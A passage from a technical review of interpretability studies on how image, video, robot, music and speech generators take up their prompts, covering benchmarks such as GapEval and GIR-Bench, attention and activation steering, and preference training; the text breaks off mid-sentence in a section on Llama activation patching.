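| BAGEL with written reasoning | 0.60 | 0.23 | 0.75 | 0.46 | 0.63 | 0.15 |

In the last row, BAGEL wrote out its reasoning before drawing, which raised its average over all the arithmetic and mapping tasks from 0.03 to 0.51. BAGEL can therefore often do the reasoning and draw the result. Without the written steps, it may never have reached the answer, since language models often need intermediate steps to do so. The improvement therefore doesn't show that BAGEL had the answer and failed to use it when it drew without writing. A fair comparison would ask BAGEL for the answer in text, also without written steps.

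The knowledge tasks are better evidence of failed transfer, because the text check had confirmed that the facts were in the model. Written reasoning raised BAGEL's score from 0.10 to 0.63 when the prompt gave the name, but only from 0.00 to 0.15 when the prompt gave the facts. Language models have the same difficulty in pure text. After training on "A is B", they often can't answer questions that start from B. Much of the failure on prompts that give the facts may therefore come from retrieving the fact rather than drawing it.

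Without written reasoning, BLIP3o scores highest on the knowledge tasks. It appends query tokens to the prompt, and the part that draws the image receives the vectors the language model computes for these tokens. For the prompt about Kaelorix's favourite fruit, Niu and colleagues converted those vectors into word probabilities. Words for his attributes, such as "kid" and "male", were prominent in the middle queries, while words for strawberries appeared in later ones and peaked at the last. The researchers compare this to reasoning that the model doesn't write down.

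The words can be read from the query vectors, but the experiment didn't test whether replacing those vectors changes the image. BLIP3o's lead over Qwen-Image is also small, and the two models differ in more than their queries. On arithmetic, BLIP3o did no better than the others, so any benefit of the queries seems limited to retrieving facts.

BAGEL partly learned to do without written reasoning. Niu and colleagues had it solve tasks with written reasoning, kept the pictures that its own interpreting part classified as correct, and discarded the reasoning. They then trained it to produce those pictures directly from the prompts. After training on one-step arithmetic, its score without written reasoning rose from 0.07 to 0.29 on one-step tasks and from 0.04 to 0.16 on three-step tasks.

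Training BAGEL directly on the harder mapping tasks failed because the model began to draw the same one of two possible objects regardless of the rules. Always drawing an apple is right for half of the training examples, and the model settled on that shortcut before it learned the rules. When the researchers trained it on easy mappings first and harder ones later, it eventually solved 64, 46 and 27 per cent of the tasks at the three levels without written reasoning.

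### What the benchmark gap can and can't locate

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Gap between Understanding and Generation within Unified Multimodal Models*, measured the difference on a wider range of tasks. Their benchmark, GapEval, has 646 questions that a model can answer in text or as an image, such as "Who is he?" and "Generate an image of him". GPT-5-mini judged the answers and agreed with human annotators on 92 per cent of 200 test items. The table gives percentages of correct answers for some of the models, all of which date from 2025:

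| Model | Category | Correct in text | Correct as image | Correct in both | Gap score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BAGEL | World knowledge | 88.2 | 58.5 | 52.2 | 56.7 |
| BAGEL | Instruction following | 59.2 | 75.7 | 46.4 | 57.4 |
| BAGEL | Reasoning | 35.7 | 5.4 | 2.5 | 87.1 |
| UniWorld-V1 | World knowledge | 93.3 | 92.7 | 87.8 | 12.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | World knowledge | 94.6 | 62.6 | 59.2 | 51.5 |
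| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | Reasoning | 61.3 | 30.5 | 12.8 | 81.8 |
| EMU3.5 | Numerical perception | 3.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 93.2 |

The gap score runs from 0 to 100 and comes from a statistical model that estimates each system's ability in text and in images, and the difficulty of each kind of task. Overall scores ranged from 50.6 for GPT-Image-1 to 89.5 for OmniGen2. The score isn't the difference between the two accuracies. EMU3.5 has one of the highest gap scores although its accuracies differ by only three points, because it failed nearly every question in both forms. The separate accuracies are therefore more informative. They also show that a system can do better in images than in text, as BAGEL did when following editing instructions.

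Wang and colleagues then fine-tuned BAGEL, OmniGen2 and Show-o on about 100 new or altered associations, such as treating a microwave oven as a rice cooker. Training on text answers changed the text answers but left the pictures almost the same, and training on pictures had the opposite effect. In Show-o, the text answers also changed much sooner than the pictures did. This is stronger evidence of separation than the benchmark scores, because the researchers changed one ability and observed the other. But training on such a small set of deliberately wrong labels may teach a model a habit of answering more than a fact, which would leave little knowledge to transfer.

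*GIR-Bench* (Li, Li et al., 2025) compares prompts that name an object with prompts that only describe it. One prompt describes the *Charging Bull*, without naming it, as a bronze sculpture that Arturo Di Modica made after the 1987 stock market crash. Every model produced worse likenesses from descriptions than from names. Qwen-Image, for instance, could draw the bull from its name but not from the description. The models can evidently draw these objects, so the difficulty arises somewhere between the description and the picture.

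Li and colleagues propose three causes:

- The language part does the reasoning, while the image part has learned to make good pictures and doesn't reliably follow the result.
- Many systems connect the two parts through a small interface that compresses the language model's state and loses details.
- Training data pairs finished captions with finished images and seldom shows the intermediate steps of working out what to draw.

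The best evidence for the first cause is a single case. A prompt described a famous phrase without quoting it. BAGEL's written reasoning correctly identified the phrase as "I Have a Dream" and produced a new prompt containing those words, but the picture didn't show them. When the researchers gave BAGEL only the new prompt, the words appeared. So BAGEL could draw the words but failed to use them the first time, when they were already in its context. The rerun also removed the original description, which might have competed with the new prompt.

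Across GIR-Bench, written reasoning had mixed effects. It raised BAGEL's score on number puzzles from 0.056 to 0.249, but lowered its score on drawing implied text from 0.163 to 0.120. High scores on the benchmark's understanding test are also inconclusive, because the test asks models to recognise an object in a photograph. A model that recognises the *Charging Bull* might still be unable to identify it from a description of its history.

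The small interface can't be the whole explanation. BAGEL processes text and images together in one transformer and has no such interface, but it did poorly on UniSandbox. BLIP3o passes everything through query tokens and did better than BAGEL at drawing newly learned facts. Testing the interface's effect would require varying its size while keeping the language model, the generator and the data the same, and none of these benchmarks did that.

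BAGEL's self-training supports part of the third cause, because more suitable training examples improved direct drawing. But those examples contained only prompts and finished pictures, so a model can learn to use some implied instructions without seeing the intermediate steps.

### When sound overrides the prompt

*The Attention Triangle in Audio-Video Models* (Polaczek, Kraicer and colleagues, 2026) examines a case where a prior seems to act through a particular path. It studies LTX-2, an open model that generates a video and its soundtrack together. The model's video and audio streams attend to the prompt and to each other.

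One prompt describes a silent pirate with a talking parrot on his shoulder. LTX-2 made the pirate speak and gave him some of the parrot's features. Most speech in videos comes from people, so the researchers suspected that attention between sound and picture was biasing the voice towards the human figure.

The attention maps were consistent with this. Video positions on the pirate put more weight on the audio tokens containing speech than positions on the parrot did. The researchers also multiplied the two attention matrices to trace the weights from the parrot to the audio and back to the video, and most of the weight ended up on the pirate. As with image models, such maps can't establish the cause.

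Comparing LTX-2 with its audio-free version gives more direct evidence. With the same prompts, problems that appeared when the model generated video and audio together were absent from silent videos. In one example, a performer's lips moved along with a puppet's only when the model also generated sound. In another, a dog came to look like the cat beside it. These are selected examples, and switching off the audio removes everything it contributes, including whatever might help.

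The intervention acted on the attention scores before the softmax. For video position $i$ and audio token $j$, Polaczek's team calculated how well the pair matched the prompt:

$$G_{ij}=p_iq_j+(1-p_i)(1-q_j).$$

Here $p_i$ is 1 if the position lies on the intended speaker and 0 otherwise, and $q_j$ measures, from 0 to 1, how strongly the audio token belongs to the requested sound. They then added $-10\,(1-G_{ij})$ to the attention score in both directions, at every block and denoising step. A parrot position and a speech token match fully, so their score stays the same. A pirate position and a speech token have $G_{ij}=0$, so their score drops by 10, which divides their attention weight by about 22,000 relative to an unchanged pair. A similar, weaker adjustment made the parrot's positions attend more to the word "parrot" and the pirate's positions attend less to it.

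Adjusting only the attention to text restored the pirate's appearance but left him speaking instead of the parrot. Adjusting only the attention between sound and picture moved the voice to the parrot but left the pirate looking like a bird. Both problems disappeared only when the researchers adjusted all the paths together. The first result is the most informative because strengthening the correct assignment in the text paths wasn't enough to overcome the link between speech and the human figure.

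The average effect is less clear than in the pirate example. A multimodal judge estimated the probability that only the intended source had made the sound at 0.122 for unmodified LTX-2, 0.114 with the text adjustment, 0.130 with the sound-picture adjustment and 0.135 with both. People who had a preference chose the full method over the alternatives in 79 per cent of comparisons on the source of the sound, and in 83 per cent on leaked appearance. The method may often improve on the alternatives without producing the requested scene.

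The method also needs a user to mark the intended speaker in the prompt and a segmentation model to find that speaker in a first, unmodified video, so the whole procedure takes about 2.5 times as long as normal generation. Because the experimenters supply the correct assignment, their success shows that changing this path can redirect the voice, but not why the path fails by itself. Polaczek and colleagues hypothesize that audio tokens carry a position in time but none within the frame, so the model matches sounds to sources based on which usually occur together.

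### Robots that perform the wrong task well

Outcomes are more objective for robots, since a simulator can record which object the gripper picked up. World action models are robot controllers that predict both future video and the robot's next movements. Several build on Wan, an open video generator, and receive the instruction through cross-attention, as many image models do.

In *Beyond Linear Decodability*, Ji, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave three of them new instructions in familiar scenes. One of the three, OpenWAM, carried out the new instruction in 5.1 per cent of attempts. In 80.9 per cent, it did the task it had originally been trained to do in that scene, so the robot could clearly handle the objects.

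The researchers then trained OpenWAM on scenes that each came with several instructions, so that the camera image no longer determined the right action. With the smaller of two training sets, success in unseen scenes rose from 11.1 to 47.8 per cent. They also trained probes to classify each image patch, from its vector, as part of the requested object or of another candidate. Changing the instruction swaps these labels while the image stays the same, so a probe that detects nothing about the instruction scores exactly 50 per cent.

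| Measurement in OpenWAM | Before | After smaller training set | After larger training set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success in unseen scenes | 11.1% | 47.8% | – |
| Probe accuracy in unseen scenes | 51.4% | 65.9% | – |
| Probe accuracy in scenes from the training collection | 51.5% | – | 77.5% |
| Attention to the words that distinguish the instructions | 0.161% | 0.143% | 0.112% |

After training, information about the target was much easier to read from the image patches, but attention to the instruction had not increased. In scene-by-scene comparisons, attention to the distinguishing words showed no reliable change with the smaller training set and fell by about a fifth with the larger one. Attention did become slightly more selective, as patches of the requested object attended to those words about 1 per cent more than patches of the other object did before training, and about 7 per cent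 more after training on the smaller set.

The evidence linking these measurements to success is correlational. In an analysis that controlled for which model was acting, a one-standard-deviation increase in probe accuracy was associated with about three times the odds of success, but this only just reached statistical significance. Within each model, the correlation was about 0.3 and not significant. Total attention to the distinguishing words had no detectable correlation with success (−0.01), though 24 instructions are too few to rule one out.

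Ji and colleagues followed up with interventions. They propose that two signals compete in the image patches, one marking the object that the model's training favours and another marking the object in the instruction. Suppose a scene contains objects A and B, and the model habitually takes B. Write $x_{j,i}$ for the vector of object $i$'s patches when the instruction asks for object $j$. The proposal is then

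$$x_{A,A}=v_A+I,\qquad x_{A,B}=v_B+P,$$

$$x_{B,A}=v_A,\qquad x_{B,B}=v_B+P+I,$$

where $v_A$ and $v_B$ represent the objects' appearance, $P$ the prior and $I$ the instruction. Running the same scene with both instructions isolates the instruction signal:

$$I=\tfrac{1}{2}\big[(x_{A,A}-x_{A,B})-(x_{B,A}-x_{B,B})\big].$$

Appearance and prior cancel because they are the same in both runs. This can reveal a difference too small for a probe to find among everything else in the vectors. The prior can't be isolated this way because it is always attached to the same object and mixed with that object's appearance.

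The team added 32 times the instruction signal to the requested object's patches, without retraining the model. On a set of picking tasks, OpenWAM's success rate rose from 3.8 to 53.0 per cent. Moving the signal associated with the prior from the habitual object to the requested one instead raised the rate to 50.8 per cent. The instruction signal was therefore already in the model in a usable form, but was too weak to control the robot. However, the team chose which patches to change, and so partly located the object for the model. Adding 32 times the natural signal is also far from how the model normally operates.

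A different training method supports the same explanation. The researchers added a training objective that rewarded the model when a linear probe could read the requested object at three of its layers. The extra examples contained instructions and object locations, but no new demonstrations of movement. OpenWAM's success rate on new instructions rose from 5.1 to 65.1 per cent, and it repeated the old task in only 11.4 per cent of attempts. In the layer they examined, the average instruction signal became about four times as large and kept nearly the same direction, while the signal associated with the prior shrank by about an eighth. The training changed the whole model, so the larger signal may not explain all of the improvement.

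Tests on a physical robot gave similar results. Every recorded demonstration of the button task pressed the red button, although green and blue ones were also on the table. When asked for green or blue, the ordinary OpenWAM failed all ten trials, but after the additional training it succeeded in all ten.

### Tasks that don't need the instruction

Many robot tests can't detect this problem. *Do VLAs Really Follow Instructions?* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) cites 2026 work by Jang and colleagues and by Lian and colleagues as evidence that robot models can often complete standard simulated tasks without relying on the instruction. If a scene contains one carrot and one plate, the model can work out the task from the image alone. The instruction $L$ then adds no information about the right action $A$ once the model has the image $O$, so $I(A;L\mid O)=0$, where $I$ now stands for mutual information.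 A high success rate on such a task doesn't show that the model follows instructions, and training on the task does little to teach it to follow them.

Park's team tested whether vision-language-action models (VLAs), which produce movements directly from camera images and an instruction, can use advice on how to do a task. They collected failed attempts and reran each one in three ways: with a new random seed, with a correction based on what had gone wrong, and with the same correction reversed, for example with "left" in place of "right". Across three general-purpose models, the correction rescued 12.8 per cent of the failures, barely more than the reversed correction (11.8 per cent) and less than half as many as a new seed (28.2 per cent).

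As in OpenWAM, the amount of attention didn't explain the failure. Across five models, the correction received between 0.41 and 1.03 times as much attention as the original instruction, but correct advice didn't clearly work better than reversed advice, even in the models that gave the correction the most attention.

Park and colleagues suspected that the training data was the cause, because one sentence usually describes a whole episode while the robot's movements change from moment to moment. They kept the demonstrations but added sentences describing the movement in each segment. With these sentences, the robots moved in the direction that a correction specified in about 84 per cent of episodes, compared with about 53 per cent without them. Chance would give 50 per cent. Task success didn't rise consistently, perhaps because it depended so little on the advice.

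The researchers therefore built tasks in which only the instruction contains a necessary detail. In one, an invisible barrier blocks one side of a carrot, and the instruction states which side is open. Every robot that picked up the carrot did so by passing over the barrier, including those trained with the added sentences. In two other tasks, the instruction specified where to grasp an object or where to place it, and the retrained models complied no more often than chance. Most of the added sentences described directions of movement, and very few mentioned parts of objects or sides to approach from. The models seem to have learned to use only the kinds of detail in those sentences.

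## Where music and speech models take up the prompt

Models that generate sound have much the same parts as image generators, but their positions are moments in time rather than places on a canvas. If the prompt is "a calm voice", the model can make the same adjustment at every moment of the clip. If the prompt is "a dog barking and then a siren", the model has to determine which moments belong to each sound and generate them differently. Speech models also receive two texts, a transcript of the words to say and a description of how to say them.

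### A few layers control many musical concepts

*TADA! Tuning Audio Diffusion Models through Activation Steering* (Staniszewski, Zaleska et al., 2026) searches for the layers that control musical concepts in three open models. AudioLDM2 uses a U-Net, Stable Audio Open uses a diffusion transformer, and Ace-Step uses a transformer trained with flow matching, a method closely related to diffusion. All three denoise the whole clip at once.

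The researchers took captions from MusicCaps, a collection of music clips with written descriptions, and changed one concept in each. "Soft female vocal" became "soft male vocal", and a violin became a trumpet. The caption pairs covered vocal gender, tempo, mood, six instruments and three genres. For each pair, the researchers ran the model on the original caption and saved the keys and values that every cross-attention layer computed from it. They then ran the model on the altered caption, inserting the saved keys and values into one layer at a time. Because these keys and values depend only on the prompt, this has the same effect as giving that layer the original caption while the other layers receive the altered one. With up to 256 pairs per concept and eight noise seeds, they generated up to 2,048 clips per concept for each layer tested.

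To measure how closely each clip matched the name of the concept, they used CLAP for vocal gender and MuQ for everything else. Both models compare audio with text, much as CLIP compares images with text. A patching score then gave the share of the gap that each layer closed. The team averaged the scores over all concepts and selected the layers that reached 0.10:

| Model | Cross-attention layers | Layers that reached 0.10 | Their average scores |
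|---|---|---|---|
| AudioLDM2 | 64 | 45, 46, 51 | 0.33, 0.15, 0.36 |
| Stable Audio Open | 24 | 12, 13, 14 | 0.22, 0.51, 0.12 |
| Ace-Step | 24 | 7, 8 | 0.29, 0.49 |

Staniszewski and colleagues describe layers 45 to 51 of AudioLDM2's 64 layers as the controlling region, although only three of those seven reached their threshold. The selection for Ace-Step was more stable. It stayed the same for every threshold from 0.10 to 0.20, and 34 prompt pairs per concept were enough to recover it.

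The score rises only when the clip moves towards the concept in the patched caption, so merely damaging the clip can't raise it. Even the strongest single layer closed only about half of the gap. The team patched one layer at a time, so the scores don't measure the combined effect of patching layers 7 and 8 of Ace-Step.

The same layers handled singers, tempos, moods, instruments and genres. Staniszewski and colleagues contrast this with image generators, where different kinds of concept mostly depend on different layers. The contrast is one of degree, since style and facts share a starting layer in SDXL. The choice of concepts may also explain part of the contrast, because all the musical concepts can describe a whole clip, which makes them more like a picture's style than like an object in one part of it.

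All three models also use T5-family text encoders, so the comparison can't show whether a different encoder would change which layers are controlling. A T5 encoder alone doesn't guarantee that the controlling layers stay the same across prompts, however, because they varied in the image model DeepFloyd, which also uses T5.

### Steering only the selected layers

The team next tested whether these layers are also good places to intervene. For each concept, they computed a steering vector from the average difference between a layer's cross-attention output on prompts that include the concept, such as "a jazz piece, with piano", and its output on the same prompts without it. They then applied the vector throughout a new clip.

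Adding a piano or raising the tempo inevitably changes the recording, so the researchers plotted the gain in the concept against how much of the original clip remained and used the area under the curve as the score. A higher score means more of the concept for the same change to the clip. The table gives average scores over piano, tempo, mood and female vocals, using MuQ to measure the concept. Scores are comparable only within a row.

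| Model | Steering all layers | Steering only the selected layers | Steering all the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| AudioLDM2 | 0.149 | 0.406 | 0.031 |
| Stable Audio Open | 0.310 | 0.334 | 0.158 |
| Ace-Step | 0.055 | 0.083 | 0.021 |

For AudioLDM2, the selected layers were 45 to 51. Steering them worked far better than steering every layer, and steering the other 57 had almost no effect. AudioLDM2 is the best example of what Staniszewski and colleagues call a "semantic bottleneck". The bottleneck is weak in Stable Audio Open, where steering the other 21 layers still achieved about half as much as steering the selected three. It is also weak for mood in Ace-Step, where steering the two selected layers gave a score of 0.049 and steering the other 22 gave 0.036. For piano in the same model it is strong, with corresponding scores of 0.141 and −0.008.

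A larger comparison covered nine concepts in Ace-Step and included changes to the prompt. The simplest of these switched partway through denoising from a neutral prompt to one that named the concept, and switching earlier made the change stronger. Another method shifted the prompt's embeddings towards the concept. Concept Sliders trained small changes to the model's weights. AUSteer, a variant of the steering vector, used only the dimensions that changed most consistently with the concept. The last method used a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites a layer's activity as a sum of a few features from a large learned set. The method then added the features associated with the concept.

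| Method | Applied to all layers | Applied only to layers 7 and 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Switching the prompt | 0.084 | 0.068 |
| Shifting the prompt's embeddings | 0.014 | 0.023 |
| Concept Sliders | 0.086 | 0.068 |
| Average-difference vector | 0.075 | 0.104 |
| AUSteer | 0.081 | 0.096 |
| Sparse autoencoder features | – | 0.118 |

Restricting the change to two layers helped when the researchers added vectors to internal activity, but not when they switched the prompt or changed the weights. Most of these averages have standard errors between 0.01 and 0.02, so many of the differences are uncertain. On CLAP, Concept Sliders on all layers (0.067) nearly tied with the autoencoder features (0.070). Prompt switching did slightly worse when only layers 7 and 8 received the new prompt, which suggests that other layers also take up some of the prompt.

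AUSteer's results show that a layer can carry a readable concept without being a good place to change it. When AUSteer could use all layers, it placed 2.4 per cent of its chosen dimensions for piano in layers 7 and 8, and 59 per cent in layer 22. Its piano score rose from 0.049 to 0.102 when the researchers confined it to layers 7 and 8. Violin showed the same pattern, with the score rising from 0.032 to 0.104. One explanation is that the piano is already part of the developing sound by layer 22, so it is easy to detect there, but little of the network remains in which to alter the music. For tempo and guitar, AUSteer placed about half or more of its dimensions in layers 7 and 8 without the restriction, and adding it didn't help.

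The researchers also collected 1,279 ratings from 32 listening sessions. Listeners rated, from 1 to 5, how well each clip took on the concept while keeping its musical identity. They preferred using the average-difference vector only in layers 7 and 8 to using it in all layers in 47 per cent of comparisons, and preferred all layers in 15 per cent. This restricted version also had the highest average rating, 3.32.

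That preference depended on how listeners rated their own musical skill. Among those who rated it low, the restricted vector scored 3.23, while a method that adjusts the model's noise predictions scored 3.38 when restricted to the same layers. Among more skilled listeners, the vector scored 3.40 and the other method 2.71. This split is tentative because a single session at the highest skill level supplied 105 of the ratings.

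### Attention maps for sound

*AIBA* (Koh, Kim and colleagues, 2025) maps AudioLDM2's cross-attention over time and pitch and compares the maps with the frequencies each instrument occupies. About 98 per cent of the marked area lay within the expected bands, and it covered about 75 per cent of those bands. Koh and colleagues conclude that attention follows the instruments. For bass, for example, it falls in the low frequencies.

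The method raises a doubt about that conclusion. Its main setting averages the attention weights over all text tokens. The weights at each position sum to one, so their average is the same everywhere, whatever the prompt, and the resulting map should be flat. The scores for different instruments are also nearly identical, with precision between 0.980 and 0.991. The paper lists an option to average only over the tokens that name an instrument, which would avoid the problem.

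Koh and colleagues also report that Stable Audio Open has no cross-attention to examine, because it joins the text tokens to the audio tokens. This conflicts with the patching study, where replacing the prompt's keys and values in one of the model's cross-attention layers closed half of the gap. It seems more likely that Koh and colleagues' software failed to capture those layers than that the layers don't exist.

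For speech, *How Do Instructions Shape Speech?* (Mathur, Sayed and colleagues, 2026) adapted the DAAM maps to CapSpeech, a model that takes a transcript and a caption such as "a calm voice speaking". CapSpeech encodes the caption with T5 and applies cross-attention to it in 25 layers at each of 24 generation steps. The researchers combined 120 captions with 30 transcripts and obtained 3,520 usable clips, each with 600 attention maps. They sorted the caption's tokens into style words such as "calm", content words such as "voice", and function words, including punctuation.

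| Type of token | Average weight at first step | Average weight at last step | Layer with the most weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Style | 0.053 | 0.010 | 17 |
| Content | 0.048 | 0.029 | 22 |
| Function | 0.086 | 0.103 | 18 |

Attention to style words fell 5.2-fold over the steps, while attention to content words fell only 1.7-fold. The differences between layers were much smaller, with style words receiving on average 28 per cent more attention in layers 13 to 24 than in layers 0 to 12. Mathur and colleagues infer that the model sets the overall style early in generation and the phrasing and timing later. In FLUX, the prompt's contributions also shrank over the steps.

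They also argue that style words act on the whole utterance, because attention to them varied less over time. The variance for function words was 9.2 times as large. But function words also received about three times as much attention at their peak layer, and tripling a signal without changing its shape multiplies its variance by nine. Most of the difference could therefore come from the amount of attention rather than how it was spread over time. Two measures that correct for the amount don't support the claim. Entropy didn't differ significantly between token types, and the ratio of the highest weight to the average was greatest for style words.

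The maps were also somewhat related to the sound. Attention to "loud" had a correlation of 0.64 with the loudness of the speech. For content words such as "voice" and "male", the average correlation was 0.54, compared with 0.28 for style words. Attention to a word can thus track loudness closely even if the word doesn't describe loudness, perhaps because attention to the caption increases whenever the voice is speaking.

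Mathur and colleagues only measured attention, and they list interventions as future work. Their results can't show that layer 17 determines the style, or that the caption stops mattering after the early steps. A direct test would be to give layer 17 a caption describing a loud voice and the other layers one describing a soft voice, then measure the loudness of the speech. Switching captions at different steps would test the timing.

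### Models that generate sound one token at a time

Autoregressive models generate a clip from beginning to end, as a language model generates text. In MusicGen, an open music model, each token represents about 20 milliseconds of sound. The model doesn't revise a token after choosing it, so an early step produces the beginning of the clip, whereas an early step in a diffusion model produces a rough version of the whole clip.

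Facchiano and colleagues (2025) used activation patching to control tempo and timbre in MusicGen. According to *Latent Space Disentanglement via Activation Steering for Interpretable Attribute Control* (2026), they found the middle layers most effective. *Steering Autoregressive Music Generation with Recursive Feature Machines* (2025) describes their controls as binary and extends steering to changes over time. Its method weights interventions across 48 layers and varies their strength on a schedule. The experimenter chooses when each change happens, so the model doesn't have to derive the timing from the prompt.

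*Discovering and Steering Interpretable Concepts in Large Generative Music Models* (Singh, Cherep and Maes, 2025) trained sparse autoencoders on five layers of each of two MusicGen models. It kept 4,697 features after discarding those that were active in too many or too few clips. Some matched familiar categories, such as taiko drums or baroque harpsichord, while others, such as one that responded to a single sustained note on any instrument, had no standard name.

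The researchers then added features one at a time while the larger model followed the prompt "Simple melody". Depending on the layer and the autoencoder, 15 to 35 per cent of features made the clip more similar to the music that had activated them most. The share was highest at layer 36 and lowest at layer 46, the second-to-last. In a listening test limited to the 50 features that had responded best to steering, ten people chose which of three clips matched an example of the target. They picked the steered clip 66 times out of 100, the unsteered clip 17 times, and a clip steered in a random direction 17 times.

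These features came from running recorded music through the model without any text. They show that MusicGen has directions that can change its output, but not that a prompt for a harpsichord activates the harpsichord feature. Finding where the model takes up that prompt would require comparing runs with different prompts.

CosyVoice3, a speech model, makes the route from instruction to sound easier to follow. Its central part is a small language model whose input places the instruction and transcript in the same sequence as the speech tokens, at 25 speech tokens per second. Koriagin, Aparin and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting and Steering a Text-to-Speech Language Model with Sparse Autoencoders*, classified features by the positions where they were most active:

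| Layer | Active mostly on text | Active on both | Active mostly on speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.3% | 42.6% | 45.1% |
| 20 | 21.6% | 4.1% | 74.3% |
| 23 (last) | 83.1% | 2.6% | 14.3% |

Features active on both text and speech were most common at layer 12, where they made up 47.3 per cent, and had nearly disappeared by layer 20. This could mean the middle layers connect the text to the sound and later layers work mostly on the sound. The sudden return to text in the last layer is less certain, because the recorded sequences there were much shorter and consisted mainly of text positions.

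Three features at layer 20 gave strong control over the speech. Increasing one raised the estimated probability of laughter from 0.015 to 0.791. Another changed the speaker's apparent gender for both male and female reference voices. A third lengthened the speech from an average of 3.96 seconds to 10.57 when adjusted in one direction and shortened it to 2.75 in the other, while preserving the words.

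Koriagin and colleagues changed these features only at speech positions and left the instruction unchanged. The voice can therefore still change at layer 20, after the model has processed the instruction in earlier layers. This doesn't establish whether an ordinary request to speak faster works through the same feature. One could test that by copying the feature's activity from a run with a fast-speech instruction into a run with a slow-speech instruction and checking whether the speech speeds up.

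### What listeners notice

Lin, Chou and colleagues tested how well speech models follow style instructions in *Do You Hear What I Mean?* (2025). They collected more than 60,000 ratings of speech from five systems, including OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini-tts and two versions of the open model Parler-TTS. Only gpt-4o-mini-tts reliably distinguished degrees, such as speaking "slightly", "very" or "extremely" fast. It also varied the strength of emotions, so that listeners heard more happiness when the prompt contained "ecstatic" rather than "satisfied".

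All five models did poorly on age, with listeners identifying the requested age group, out of four, at most 29.4 per cent of the time. When gpt-4o-mini-tts was asked for a child's voice, listeners judged the speaker to be an adult in 121 of 180 ratings and a child in only seven. When it was asked for an elderly voice, they judged the speaker to be an adult in 163 of 180. A speaker's age, like speed, applies to the whole clip, so a model can fail even when an instruction requires no timing. The bias towards adult voices resembles the learned priors that override prompts in image models, though these tests don't show where in a model it arises.

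Emphasis does require timing, because the model has to stress one particular word. gpt-4o-mini-tts again did best, with listeners identifying the requested word 26.5 per cent of the time, compared with about 14 per cent for guessing. Scores were low partly because emphasis is hard to hear. On check recordings with known emphasis, listeners picked the right word only 41 per cent of the time, and on the check recordings for age they were right 59 per cent of the time. The scores therefore exaggerate how often the systems failed, but the systems did badly even relative to listeners' accuracy on the check recordings. All five systems date from 2025 or earlier, so the results don't describe current commercial speech models.

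### A dog, then a siren

When a prompt asks for several sounds, a model can leave one out or produce them in the wrong order. *Improving Text-to-Audio Instruction Following* (Kuan, Kim and colleagues, 2026) measures these failures separately. It uses Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, a language model that accepts audio, to judge which requested sounds a clip contains and in what order.

They then used such judgements to train TangoFlux, an open text-to-audio model. For each prompt, TangoFlux generated several clips, and a smaller judge from the same family checked them. A clip with every sound in the right order became the preferred example, and one with a missing sound or a wrong order became the rejected example. Direct preference optimisation then adjusted the model to make the preferred clip more likely relative to the rejected one. The training set contained 60,000 prompts. The last rows of the table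 come from S3Bench, a new set of short stories in sound with two to four events each:

| Prompts | Training | All sounds present | Right order, if all present | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two sounds | Before | 77.9% | 92.4% | 72.0% |
| Two sounds | After | 89.0% | 96.1% | 85.5% |
| Three sounds | Before | 48.3% | 67.9% | 32.8% |
| Three sounds | After | 69.1% | 79.6% | 55.0% |
| Four sounds | Before | 24.0% | 31.7% | 7.6% |
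| Four sounds | After | 41.3% | 44.6% | 18.4% |
| Stories | Before | 43.7% | 82.3% | 35.3% |
| Stories | After | 59.2% | 85.1% | 49.9% |

Before the extra training, most TangoFlux clips for prompts with four sounds lacked at least one of them. When all four were present, they were in the right order 31.7 per cent of the time, compared with 4 per cent expected by chance. The requested order evidently influences TangoFlux's output, though not reliably. AudioLDM2 showed little sign of using it. With two sounds, it got the order right 55.7 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent expected by chance. The extra training raised both the share of complete clips and the share in the right order, but it raised the share of complete clips more.

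The judge also makes mistakes, recognising all the sounds in only 70.9 per cent of test recordings assembled from four known sounds, so the absolute scores for four sounds are rough. Using related models for training and evaluation could also reward shared errors. Human checks reduce this concern. On 150 generated clips, people agreed with the evaluation judge on 89.8 per cent of individual sounds. In a separate comparison on ordinary captions, subjective ratings of how well the clips matched their prompts rose from 3.39 to 4.28 after training, while quality ratings hardly changed.

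When Kuan and colleagues ranked the clips by CLAP score instead of the detailed judgements, the trained model fully followed 37.3 per cent of the three-sound prompts, compared with 55.0 per cent. CLAP can give a high score to a clip that contains the most prominent sound but omits another or reverses the order. Training only on the good clips, without contrasting them with bad ones, gave 37.1 per cent.

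All the preferred clips came from the model itself, so it could already follow some of these prompts some of the time. The training made it succeed more often, but this doesn't show which stage had been failing. The text encoder might lose the order of the sounds, or the model might encode the order but fail to place each sound at the right time.

The layer searches in music models can't show which layers control the order of sounds. They used CLAP and MuQ to measure what a patch changed, and CLAP is poor at detecting order. The steering vectors also averaged activity over the whole clip, which removes any information about when a sound should occur. None of these studies ran the experiment needed to locate those layers, which is to swap between "a dog barks, then a siren sounds" and "a siren sounds, then a dog barks" one layer at a time, using a metric that can distinguish the two results.

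## Where language models turn an instruction into behaviour

Unlike most image and music generators, a chatbot reads the prompt and writes the answer with the same layers. Given a short list ("fruit: mango, metal: iron") and a request for the value under "fruit", those layers have to interpret the request, find "mango" and predict it as the next word. Saying where the model represents, delivers or uses the request requires naming a position in the text as well as a layer.

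### Three stages in one stack of layers

The layers turn the instruction's tokens into vectors, which later tokens look up through attention. At the last position before the answer, the upper layers use the information gathered there to choose the next word. Later tokens can't change the instruction's vectors, so these stay fixed and the model can look them up again for every word it writes. In this respect, they resemble the output of a frozen text encoder.

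The comparison fails because a language model has no finished encoding that all its layers share. At a later token, layer 5 can read only the instruction vectors that layer 4 produced, and layer 20 only those from layer 19. These vectors also depend on the order of the prompt, since they can contain information about the list, including the item the instruction refers to, only if the list comes before the instruction.

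### When the model has finished reading the instruction

In *Where does an LLM begin computing an instruction?*, Pola and Balasubramanian (2025) looked for the depth at which the answer stops depending on the instruction's words. They used three tasks: returning the value under a requested field, naming the person who wanted to visit a requested place, and returning the first or last letter of a word. They paired each prompt with another that differed only in a keyword. Given the list "glyph: sigma, fruit: orange", the correct answer is "sigma" if the keyword is "glyph" and "orange" if it is "fruit".

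The researchers ran both prompts through Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters. They copied the keyword's vectors at one layer from the source run into the other run and checked whether the answer changed to match. The flip rate for layer $\ell$ is

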